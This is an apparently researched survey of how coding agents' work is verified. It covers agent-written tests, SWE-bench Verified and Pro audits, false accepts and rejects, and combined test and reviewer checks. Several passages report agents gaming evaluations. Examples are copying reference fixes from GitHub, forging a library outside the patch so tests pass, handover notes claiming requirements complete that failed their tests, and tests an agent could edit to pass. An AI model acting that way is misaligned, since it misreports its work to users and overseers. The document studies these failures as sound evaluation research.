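There is little sign that agents which write tests do better work on repairs to existing projects. Such an improvement could make the tests worth having even if they miss many faults. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined attempts by six models at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5.2 created a new test file in 2.4% of its attempts and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% of its attempts and solved 63.4%.

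Those models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the instructions and compared each model with itself. When asked to write new tests, GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27 others, leaving its total at 359. Gemini 3 Pro solved five fewer tasks with the same kind of request. When told not to write test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and DeepSeek V3.2 solved 9 fewer. None of these differences was statistically significant. The result for Kimi K2 Thinking is compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points, so it doesn't prove that the tests were useless. Kimi K2 Thinking read about half as many tokens without the tests.

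The projects in SWE-bench Verified have test suites written by people, and the agents could run those or try out code without saving it in a test file. An agent that builds a new program has no such suite, so Chen and colleagues' results may not apply to such an agent.

The study also shows that much of the code agents put in test files prints values rather than testing them. For all five models that wrote enough files to compare, statements that print a value outnumbered assertions, which compare a value with the expected one and fail if they differ. On solved tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of 20 such print statements and five assertions. When a script only prints a value, the agent has to decide whether the value is right, so the check relies on model judgment even though it runs code.

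### Checks that reject every solution

The checks that models wrote in *VerifierBench* were poor at accepting valid solutions, mostly because some checks rejected everything. In the records that the researchers analysed, these checks produced 88% to 96% of each model's outright rejections of valid solutions. In a separate batch of checks by GPT-6 Astra, about a third rejected everything, and the rest produced less than 7% of the rejections of valid solutions.

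One task involved a bank customer's application for a credit card. GPT-6 Astra wrote a check with a list of the tools an agent was allowed to use, but the list left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task permitted. All nine valid solutions used the lookup, so the check rejected them.

GPT-6 Astra tried its check on a sample solution it had written, but the sample also left out the lookup. By then it had used up its allowance of test runs, so it never saw the check accept anything, and it said in its final message that this part of the testing was incomplete. In other cases, the check accepted the agent's sample only because the sample happened to satisfy a rule that the task didn't contain. One check for a Django repair rejected correct solutions that edited a file named `__init__.py`. The agent had tried only solutions that edited another file, and more samples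 of that kind would also have passed.

The researchers conclude that an agent should confirm that its check accepts a correct solution, then try it on other kinds of correct solutions. They didn't test whether this advice works, but following it can at least help distinguish a check that fails because the code is wrong from one that rejects everything.

### Naming a technique rarely helps

Software testers have many techniques for finding faults that simple examples miss. In *agentic testing* (September 2026), the programmer Luu examined whether telling an agent to use one of these techniques improves its programs. Luu had GPT-5.6 Sol implement the Zstandard data-compression format in Rust, and compared 26 versions of the prompt, most of which named a testing technique or tool, and four longer sets of testing instructions. Luu ran each of the 30 a total of 160 times, half at each of two levels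 of reasoning effort, and graded the programs with hidden tests.

No version did far better than the rest, and the plain prompt with no testing instructions scored well above average. Luu warns against taking the exact order seriously, because the differences are small and some had odd causes. The logs are more informative than the ranking and show that agents mostly wrote their usual tests and added a superficial use of the requested technique.

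Differential testing, for example, needs two programs that are unlikely to share a fault. None of the 160 agents told to use it wrote two full implementations. When they wrote part of the program twice, they generally wrote it the same way and put the same bug in both versions. Agents told to use mutation testing rarely did. Agents told to use fuzzing, which runs a program on many random inputs, mostly sent random bytes that the program rejected at once. Only ten agents generated random inputs with a valid structure, and five of those agents found real bugs.

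Poorly chosen inputs also hid faults that the tests seemed to cover. Zstandard writes some data in one direction and reads it in the other, and agents often got the order wrong. Some tested the order with palindromes, which are the same in both directions. Another feature splits data into four streams, and some agents made all four identical in their tests, so a program that mixed them up still passed.

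A short set of instructions that Luu wrote in a few minutes scored highest. It told the agent to think of likely mistakes and alternative interpretations before writing code, and to find inputs on which these would give different results. In the discount example, an order for exactly three mugs is such an input. The instructions also called for checking in a fresh context, but the agents seldom did this, and one that had identified the reversed order as a risk still tested it with a palindrome. A later version of *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* reports similar results for IMAP, a protocol for reading email, with 40 runs per prompt.

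Instructions to write the tests first did poorly in Luu's experiment, which seems to conflict with Konstantinou and colleagues' finding that tests written without the code detect more faults. However, the tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' study came from a new conversation, while Luu's agent wrote the tests and the program in the same one, so the same misreading could affect both, whichever came first.

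### What improves these tests

When code and tests share a misreading of the task, the most direct remedy is to have an independent agent write the tests. *Who Verifies the Builder?* argues that a second agent helps only if it doesn't adopt the first one's interpretation, for instance by reading its code, explanation or tests. The main agent should therefore give the test writer the user's original request, not a summary by the agent that wrote the code. In Konstantinou and colleagues' study, a fresh start helped even when the model was the same, but it raised the share of faults caught only from 14% to 25%.

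Having a different model write the tests might make them more independent. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that models from one family have similar blind spots, so two of them together miss nearly as much as either one alone. Results from TestSuiteBench suggest that combining models from different companies helps only a little. Opus 5's test suites detected 54% of the mutants, and adding the suites by GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash raised this to 59%. If the three models had missed mutants independently, only about 18% would have escaped all three, but 41% did. Shared blind spots may not explain the whole gap, since some mutants are harder to catch than others.

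Writing tests from a precise specification can correct both wrong expected results and missing inputs. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) recommends a short numbered list of rules with one check for each. Without such a list, a model may never test an unusual case, or it may guess the expected result and reject correct code. The list supplies both the case and the result, so the tests detect more faults and raise fewer false alarms. This method needs about two extra model calls and suits tasks with a handful of rules and clear behaviour for invalid input. For the shop, the list would include the rules that three mugs cost the full price and four get the discount. If the agent writes the list, it can repeat its misreading there, but an owner who doesn't read code can correct two lines of English.

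Mutation testing shows an agent where its tests are weak. The agent makes a small change to its own program, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, and runs the tests. If they all pass, they don't check that behaviour, and the agent can add one that does. However, mutation testing can't reveal that the agent misread the task. In the discount example, replacing `>=` with `>` produces the program the owner wanted, but the agent's test fails when run on it, and that failure counts as a success in the mutation score.

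There is little direct evidence on how much agents gain from mutation testing. On TestSuiteBench, Opus 5 tried to create mutants in 33 of the 165 tasks without being asked, more often than the other models whose logs the researchers examined. It also had the highest score. But GPT-5.6 Sol never tried to create mutants and still scored higher than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which sometimes did.

A reference program, by contrast, supplies correct answers but doesn't show which cases to test. When Egashira and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the original program as well as the specification, the validity of its tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but its mutation score barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. Raising the model's reasoning effort improved the mutation score more, from 31.3% at the lowest setting to 46.5% at the highest, for about five times the cost.

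People can also show an agent what good tests look like. Willison (2026) finds that agents pick up the patterns of an existing test suite without extra prompting, and that their new tests tend to match it in quality. Luu gets acceptable results by guiding an agent to set up a sound testing structure and then letting it add tests. Both reports come from practice, and neither includes a controlled comparison.

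Developers can train models to check their work better. Luo and colleagues had a small model produce a solution, then let a stronger model take over, check it and repair any errors. They trained the small model on the stronger model's part of the successful runs. On TerminalBench 2.1, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 46% to 63%, while training on the stronger model's complete runs raised it only to 55%. The gain came partly from better first solutions and partly from what the model did afterward.

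None of these measures protects the tests from the agent being tested. An agent that can change the tests can pass them without doing the work, so the usual solution is to use hidden or protected tests.

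## What human-written tests accept and reject by mistake

Hidden tests keep an agent from changing the standard it has to meet, but the people who wrote the tests may have set that standard badly. Coding benchmarks are good for measuring this because dozens of agents have submitted patches for the same tasks, and researchers later examined both the patches that passed and those that failed.

### How SWE-bench grades a patch

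SWE-bench (2023) contains 2,294 tasks taken from the history of 12 open-source Python projects. Each task pairs an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) with the pull request that resolved it. The pull request contains the developers' repair, called the gold patch or reference patch, and new or edited tests. An agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and returns a patch without seeing the tests.

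The grader applies the agent's patch to the old code, adds the developers' tests from the pull request, and runs the test files that the pull request changed. A parser then reads the log to check whether every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test passed.

Most of the research covers two subsets, SWE-bench Lite with 300 tasks and SWE-bench Verified with 500. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company made Verified in 2024 by having three expert software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and removing those with unclear descriptions or unfair tests.

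The developers wrote these tests to show that their own repairs worked and to notice if someone broke them later, so they had little reason to consider how someone else might solve the same issue, or fail to. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, see this as the root of the problem, because the tests check one particular patch, while a benchmark needs tests that can tell any correct patch from any wrong one. The tests can accept patches with mistakes that the developer's repair didn't contain, and can reject correct patches that lack details specific to that repair.

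### A repair that stops halfway

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a false accept on the task django-11276 in *Probe to Generate*. Django's `escape` function makes text safe to display on a web page by replacing special characters with codes. The requested change altered the format of its output. For example, an apostrophe used to become `&#39;` and now becomes `&#x27;`. A browser displays both as an apostrophe, so the change looks harmless.

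But another function, `urlize`, depends on that format. It turns web addresses in a text into links, and when the text has already been through `escape`, it first has to turn the codes back into characters. The developers therefore changed both functions. Trae, a coding agent from ByteDance, changed only `escape`, so `urlize` still searched for the old code.

| | Developers' repair | Trae's patch |
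|---|---|---|
| `escape` writes the new format | Yes | Yes |
| `urlize` understands the new format | Yes | No |
| Developers' test, which checks the output of `escape` | Passes | Passes |
| New test, which runs both functions and checks the link | Passes | Fails |

The patch removed the issue's visible symptom, and the benchmark counted it as correct. As with the stale price, only a test that runs the two functions in sequence can reveal the fault.

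Li, Xu and colleagues found gaps in human-written tests by altering the developers' fixes and keeping the altered versions, called mutants, that still passed all the original tests. At least one mutant survived on 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A surviving mutant shows that the tests leave some behaviour unchecked, but it may contain a mistake that no agent would make.

The researchers then had a model write tests that pass on the developers' repair and fail on a surviving mutant. They also rewrote the repair without changing its behaviour and discarded any tests that failed on the rewritten version, because those tests depended on how the code was written. This left 1,014 new tests for 211 tasks. Adding them lowered the solve rates of ten leading agents by 4.2% to 9.0%.

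### How many passing patches are wrong

Several groups have tried to count false accepts, and their figures differ partly because the groups use different methods to decide whether a patch is wrong.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and ran them on the developers' repair and the agents' patches. When a patch behaved differently from the repair, two of the researchers read the tests and patches and decided whether the original tests had been inadequate. In one such case, a curve-fitting function in seaborn, a library for drawing charts, had to handle missing data. The original test used data with gaps in both the x and y values. A patch by an IBM agent passed it but stopped with an error when only the x values had gaps.

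The researchers found 23 tasks with inadequate tests in SWE-bench Lite and 26 in SWE-bench Verified. Agents had submitted 599 patches that passed the tests for the 23 Lite tasks, and 170 of them (28%) were wrong. For the 26 Verified tasks, 92 of 584 (16%) were wrong. These percentages cover only the tasks with inadequate tests, so they aren't error rates for either benchmark as a whole.

UTBoost also found a fault in the grader's parser, which couldn't handle test results that ran over two lines of the log and sometimes mistook a descriptive message, such as "Tests altering of the primary key.", for the name of a test. After fixing the parser, the researchers found 79 more patches in Verified that had wrongly counted as passing, though the tests themselves may have been good.

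SWE-bench's grader runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's existing test files on the passing patches of three tools, CodeStory, Learn-by-Interact and OpenHands, on SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed, which lowered the tools' solve rates by 4.5 percentage points.

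The researchers then looked for errors that no developer's test would catch. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a model the agent's patch and the developers' fix, and asks for a test that passes on one and fails on the other. It found a difference in 29.6% of the passing patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, because an issue may allow several behaviours. They therefore examined 77 of these patches by hand, using the issue, the code and the new tests, and judged 22 (29%) certainly wrong.

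One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. With automatic evaluation switched off, SymPy raised an error about imaginary coordinates for points that had none. CodeStory's patch prevented the error by skipping the check in that mode, so SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

From this sample, Wang, Pradel and Liu estimate that about 11% of the passing patches were wrong and that these patches raised the tools' scores by roughly six points. Li, Xu and colleagues later cited the 29.6% as the share of incorrect patches, but it is the share that behave differently, not all of which are incorrect.

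SWE-ABS strengthens the tests in two stages. In the first, it analyzes the program to find the lines that affect the developers' change or depend on it, and a model writes tests for any of those lines that the existing tests never run. The model also loosens any new test that requires an incidental detail of the developers' change, such as the exact wording of an error message.

The second stage looks for wrong behaviour in code that the tests do run. A model writes plausible but faulty versions of the repair that pass the original tests. Three models vote on whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it is equivalent to the repair. If a faulty version passes the strengthened tests, a model writes another test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails them, a model relaxes the tests that rejected it.

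Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified, and 2,184 of the patches failed. The score of the leading agent, Trae with ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

| Method | What decides that a patch is wrong | Share of passing patches that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
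| All of the project's tests (Wang and colleagues) | Tests that developers had already written | 7.8% |
| PatchDiff and review by hand (Wang and colleagues) | The researchers' judgment on a sample | About 11% |
| SWE-ABS | Tests that a model wrote with the developers' repair in view | 19.8% |

The 7.8% is the most reliable of these figures, but it is a lower limit because it leaves out errors that no developer had tested for. The 19.8% depends most on models, and some of the rejected patches may have been acceptable. In the researchers' main example, django-10973, the task was to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which has to be text. The developers' repair converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches didn't, but they passed the original test because it used only text passwords. The new test also uses a number. The issue, as Yu, Cao and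 colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so a reviewer could call the missing conversion a bug or the new test unfair.

The studies also covered different agents. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined three tools that were among the best at the end of 2024, while the SWE-ABS list included agents built on Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. Stronger models have since replaced all of them. The current share could be higher or lower, because stronger models make fewer errors but, as Iyengar found, tests miss more of the errors they do make. For the agents in these studies, a pass was probably reliable 80% to 90% of the time.

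### Correct patches that fail

Researchers have to examine failures to find false rejects. In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI examined the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. In 59.4% of the tasks, the reviewers found flaws that made the task extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable model or person.

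OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (27.6%), selecting them because o3 often failed them, and unfair tests would be more common among such tasks. About 82 of the audited tasks (59%) were flawed, which is 16% of the benchmark. The audit did not cover the other 362 tasks, so the true share for the whole benchmark could be higher than 16%, but it can't be near 59% unless the tasks that o3 solved reliably are also badly flawed.

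The most common problem, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires one particular implementation. In the task pylint-4551, the agent has to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The developers put part of their solution in a new function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, and their tests import that function by name. An agent that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test of the code's behaviour can run.

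In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests check for features that the description doesn't request. The pull request behind sympy-18199 fixed three issues with one mathematical function, but the task describes only the third. Models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other flaws.

If 16% of the tasks are out of reach, an agent that solves everything else scores about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. A gain of a few more points might therefore show only that a model had seen the answers. OpenAI found signs of this in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly specify. The model's reasoning included a statement that Django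 introduced a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified.

The two kinds of error also push a benchmark's score in opposite directions, so the score can be right when many of the verdicts are wrong. With p, t and a as before, the share of results that pass is

score = p·t + (1−p)·a

Suppose an agent solves 75 of 100 tasks correctly, and the tests accept 85% of correct patches and 45% of wrong ones. About 64 correct patches and 11 wrong ones pass, so the agent's score matches its true success rate of 75%. But about 11 of the 25 rejected patches are correct. The two kinds of error cancel out in the total score but not in the verdict on a single patch, so the tests may be good enough for ranking agents but not for deciding whether to deliver a particular patch.

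### Audits of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark maintained by Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task includes a list of requirements, which should prevent some of the unfair rejections. The best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

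OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts, and OpenAI then reviewed these tasks twice. In the first review, agents based on Codex investigated each task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the second, five engineers reviewed each task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

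"Broken" covers both kinds of error. Some tests were too strict or enforced requirements missing from the instructions, and some instructions pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about these weak tests, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the agents in only 4.1%.

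*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger review, in which the benchmark's maintainers, a team from Scale AI and Reflection AI, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89. Da had also worked on the original benchmark, so this was not an independent audit, but the maintainers had little incentive to exaggerate the benchmark's faults.

| Main defect | Tasks repaired or removed | Usual effect |
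|---|---|---|
| Faulty grading program or environment | 247 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests need something that the instructions don't state | 141 | Rejects correct work |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 34 | Accepts incomplete work |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 22 | Makes the task too easy |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 15 | Rejects correct work |
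| Other | 21 | Varies |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, but that doesn't mean 66% of its verdicts were wrong. For 223 of them, the only specific repair was to the files that control grading, for example to stop the grader from running a whole project's tests when it needed only a few. Another 15 of the edits, listed under "other", fixed no defect.

One of the unstated requirements appeared in vuls, a security scanner. The agent had to make the scanner list the applications on a Mac. If the scanner couldn't read an application's name, the instructions seemed to require the name of its folder, so agents reported `Sample.app`. The test expected `Sample`, because the developers' fix removed the `.app` ending. No model had solved this task, but all five systems the researchers tried solved it once the instructions specified removing the ending.

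A fault in the grader could make it reject good work even when the instructions were clear. In a task for flipt, a program for switching software features on and off, every correct patch also had to update an example settings file. The developers' tests came with their own edit to that file. When the agent had already edited it, the grader couldn't add the tests, so it recorded a failure. This happened in 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3. The repaired grader restores the file before adding the tests.

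When the instructions and tests disagreed, Dan and colleagues corrected the instructions rather than loosening the test, or removed the task if the test was at fault. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' repair, then had to solve the task from the new instructions alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. Anyone who writes acceptance tests for an agent could use the same procedure, but it is slow. The engineers' review took 404 hours.

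On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the weakest of the 11 systems tested 87.2%. Most of the strongest agents' earlier failures therefore seem to have come from the tasks or the grading. But the review was better at finding false rejects than false accepts, so these scores don't show that 99% of the patches are correct. One of its two audits looked only at failed runs. The engineers also wrote no new tests, so any weak test that nobody noticed is still in the benchmark. When Yu, Cao and colleagues tried SWE-ABS on 150 tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro, they could strengthen the tests for about half of them, as on SWE-bench Verified, so harder tasks don't seem to come with better tests.

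Agents also passed in ways that the tests could not detect. During the repairs, one leading model copied the developers' solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and only 237 of those still passed once the researchers blocked GitHub. According to Dan and colleagues, a separate project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, also blocked such leaks, and 186 of one model's passes became failures while 15 failures became passes. A user might be happy with a copied repair that works, but not with a patch that relies on a forged library. When some agents couldn't download a library, they forged a copy on their own machine, outside the patch. The tests passed there but failed on a clean machine, which is a good reason to start from a clean checkout.

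OpenAI now hopes for benchmarks that experienced developers design specifically for evaluation, instead of ones assembled from old pull requests. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) takes that approach. Engineers from Toptal's network designed, built and verified every task.

### Patches that maintainers would not merge

Even a perfect test of behaviour leaves out much of what a project wants from a change. Maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project, also care whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. To see how much this matters, researchers asked four active maintainers (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) to review 296 pull requests that AI agents had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks from these projects. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

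The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They either accepted it or requested changes, giving a main reason for the request. They worked without the projects' automatic checks, which no longer ran on such old code, but they knew the patches had passed tests. They also waived the usual requirement to include new tests, which made the review easier for the agents to pass.

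Maintainers don't always agree about what to merge, so the researchers mixed in 47 of the original human patches. All of these had been merged years earlier, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. The researchers used that rate as the baseline and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would therefore have an adjusted score of 34/68, or 50%.

After this adjustment, roughly half of the agents' patches that had passed the tests were not good enough to merge. Across the models, the share of tasks with a mergeable patch was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as unpredictable about agents' patches as about people's, which is plausible but hard to check.

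Not every patch the maintainers rejected was a false accept by the tests. Their main reasons were that a patch did not fix the issue, broke other code, or was of poor quality. A patch that does not fix the issue or breaks other code is wrong in the same sense as Trae's repair of `escape`. A poor-quality patch may still do everything the issue asks, and whether it meets the parent goal depends on whether the user wanted working code or code that the project can maintain. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Claude models.

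The agents had one attempt and no feedback. A human contributor who is asked for changes usually makes them and resubmits the patch, and an agent could often do the same. The researchers therefore don't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do, and they think better instructions might fix many of the problems. All five models are also more than a year old. The researchers found weak evidence that the benchmark score was rising faster than the share of mergeable patches, but the evidence disappeared when they counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

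The maintainers also looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid patch for only one task. In OpenAI's audit, most of the often-failed tasks had unfair tests. Both findings can be true because an unfair test matters only when an agent writes a correct patch, and weaker models more often fail because their patches are wrong. OpenAI also picked tasks that a strong model kept failing. As models improve, unfair tests will cause a larger share of the remaining failures.

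### Many tests passed, few assignments finished

In all these benchmarks, a requirement that the agent was never told about is a flaw, but in real work such requirements are normal and the agent should ask about them. *SWE-CoWork* (2026) makes asking part of the task by placing the agent in a simulated software company with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only some of the assignment's requirements. The agent has to collect the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions and write the code, which hidden tests grade. The benchmark has 101 assignments, each in a different real project.

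The assignments are much larger than the repairs in SWE-bench. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the agent starts with about 200 words of instructions and has eight hours. The reference solution adds an average of nearly 3,000 lines of code in 60 files. An assignment counts as complete only if all its tests pass.

| Model | Fail-to-pass tests passed | Assignments completed |
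|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

These were the best three of the 11 models tested, and the first two were very recent when the paper appeared in November 2026. A user who needed the whole assignment would have received it less than 8% of the time. Someone who saw only that nearly two-thirds of the tests passed might think that the work was mostly done.

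The agents' difficulty in collecting requirements explains only part of this. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start, the share of tests passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but neither model completed any more assignments. Something was nearly always still missing or wrong. A few overly strict tests could have the same effect, because a single unfair test makes an assignment impossible to complete. Given what the audits found in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, that possibility is worth checking.

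The researchers followed Claude Opus 5.5's work requirement by requirement. It usually asked the right colleague first, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague asked it to wait, it often never asked again (153 of 450 cases). Of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, 56% concerned one that the agent knew about but had not implemented correctly.

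In the handover notes it wrote at the end of each assignment, the agent reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. This detailed analysis covers only one model, and another model, GPT-6 Astra, classified its behaviour. A third model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the colleagues, and real colleagues might have followed up on their own promises to reply.

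## Combining the two checks and acting on the verdict

Tests and model reviewers both let some wrong work through, so a system can require both to approve a result. How much this helps depends on how often the second check catches errors that the first one misses. After a rejection, the agent needs some information to find the fault, and a mistaken rejection can lead it to damage correct work.

### Two checks in series

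Suppose, as before, that 70 of 100 results are correct, and that tests accept 95% of the correct results and 30% of the wrong ones. A model then reviews only the results that passed. If its errors are independent of the tests' errors, it accepts wrong results that passed the tests at the same rate as it would accept any other wrong results. The table compares a lenient reviewer with a more discerning one.

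| Checks | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Reliability of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 66.5 | 9.0 | 88% |
| Tests, then a reviewer that accepts 95% of correct and 85% of wrong work | 63.2 | 7.7 | 89% |
| Tests, then a reviewer that accepts 90% of correct and 30% of wrong work | 59.9 | 2.7 | 96% |

The lenient reviewer rejects 3.3 correct results and only 1.4 wrong ones, so it is worth having only if delivering a wrong result is at least about two and a half times as bad as rejecting a correct one. The other reviewer rejects 6.3 wrong results, but it also rejects 6.7 more correct ones.

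Adding a reviewer can bring no gain if it accepts the same wrong results as the tests. The reviewer accepts 30% of all wrong work, which is 9 of the 30 wrong results. If these are the same nine that passed the tests, the review removes correct results but no wrong ones, and reliability falls to 87%, slightly below that of the tests alone. If the reviewer accepts 60% of the wrong results that passed the tests, reliability is 92%. So the rate to measure is how often the reviewer accepts wrong work that has passed the tests.

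In the shop's discount example, a reviewer that also reads "more than three mugs" as three or more will approve both the faulty code and the faulty test. A review after the tests would raise reliability from 88% to about 90%, based on the rates that Cuadron and Gupta measured when Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed finished code.

A system could instead accept a result when either check approves it. With the more discerning reviewer and independent errors, this rule accepts nearly all the correct results but also 15 of the 30 wrong ones, and reliability falls to 82%. The rule is useful mainly for finding good work that overly strict tests have rejected.

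### Code for the recorded state, a model for the rest

Executable checks usually run first, and a model judges only the requirements they don't cover. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model decides which requirements those are while turning a request into an executable check.

The model receives the request and the starting environment, but no solution or attempt at the task. It also receives a list of the evidence that will exist when the check runs, such as a database before and after the work. The check compares the two states to settle every requirement it can, and uses the agent's conversation only for what the state can't show. If no evidence could settle a requirement, the model has to mark it as unchecked instead of inventing a criterion. A system could pass those requirements to a model judge or a person.

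In one customer-service task, an ordinary coding agent wrote a check that accepted a run because the conversation contained a date of birth, even though the database had no record of identity verification. The check that Veritas produced inspected the database and rejected the run.

Veritas also supplies a library of rules from fields such as airline operations and banking, which the model can search for requirements that a request doesn't state. It gives the model nine short principles for writing the check, such as testing an error's type instead of its exact message. The system then runs the finished check. If the check crashes or accepts the untouched starting state, the model gets one chance to rewrite it.

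Zhang and colleagues compared these checks with the verdicts of four benchmarks, after screening the benchmarks' own checks for faults. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. With the model GLM-5.2, Veritas scored between 0.47 and 0.79, which was 0.03 to 0.08 above the best of seven ordinary agent programs on each benchmark. But with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's Codex program did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks with usable results.

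Most of the mistakes were false rejects, as in VerifierBench. On Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The trial run can't catch this fault because it doesn't include a correct solution. Extra information could also make the checks worse. On the customer-service benchmark, agreement fell from 0.79 to 0.25 when the model had the evidence list and the rule library but not the writing principles, because it added more requirements and rejected more correct work. Failing a generated check is therefore a reason to examine the result more closely, not proof of an error. Most of the attempts in this experiment were artificial, such as an empty run or a reference solution with one damaged file, and real attempts may be harder to judge.

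A model that judges the remaining requirements needs more than a text summary of the work. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) examines 2,464 written criteria from a benchmark of financial tasks. Some require a judge to recompute a figure from its inputs, and two criteria of the same kind can require different files. The paper therefore recommends letting the judge decide which files to open as it works. Converting a file to text can also remove information the judge needs. For example, the text of a spreadsheet may show the right total but not whether a formula produced it.

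### Choosing among several attempts

Many of the combined checks that have been measured pick the attempt most likely to be correct from an agent's several complete attempts at a task, which is easier than accepting or rejecting a single result. *R2E-Gym* (2025) compared tests, a model and a combination of the two on 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified.

A specially trained testing agent wrote new tests for each issue. A second model read the request, the patch and the record of the agent's work, including the output of its commands, and estimated the probability that the patch was correct. The combined method keeps only the patches that this model ranks highest, then removes any that do worse than others on the project's existing tests. It scores the rest by a simple sum:

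score = number of new tests passed + model's estimated probability

Suppose three patches remain. They pass 8, 8 and 6 of the new tests, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.90 and 0.95. Adding the two numbers gives scores of 8.40, 8.90 and 6.95, so the second patch wins. The probability adds at most one point, so it mainly affects the choice between patches that pass the same number of tests.

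Such ties were common. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the wrong ones. On a small share of tasks, up to 10% of the tests were harmful, passing wrong patches and failing correct ones. When the model wrongly approved a patch for SymPy, the mathematics library, the passages that most influenced it included the agent's own statement that the fix worked. But the agent's record also contained useful evidence, since the model chose worse when it was given only the patches.

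*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) replaced the tests with a checklist. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the project and wrote specific criteria, such as which class the patch should change. GPT-5 then marked each criterion met or not met for each of 16 patches, without running any code or reading the agent's explanations. Each criterion has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weight of the criteria it meets divided by the total weight.

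The candidates were stronger in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among three patches for each task, one each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved in these experiments.

| Method | Attempts per task | Average or single attempt | Chosen attempt | At least one attempt correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *R2E-Gym*, generated and existing tests | 26 | 34.4% | 43.7% | 64.4% |
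| *R2E-Gym*, model | 26 | 34.4% | 42.8% | 64.4% |
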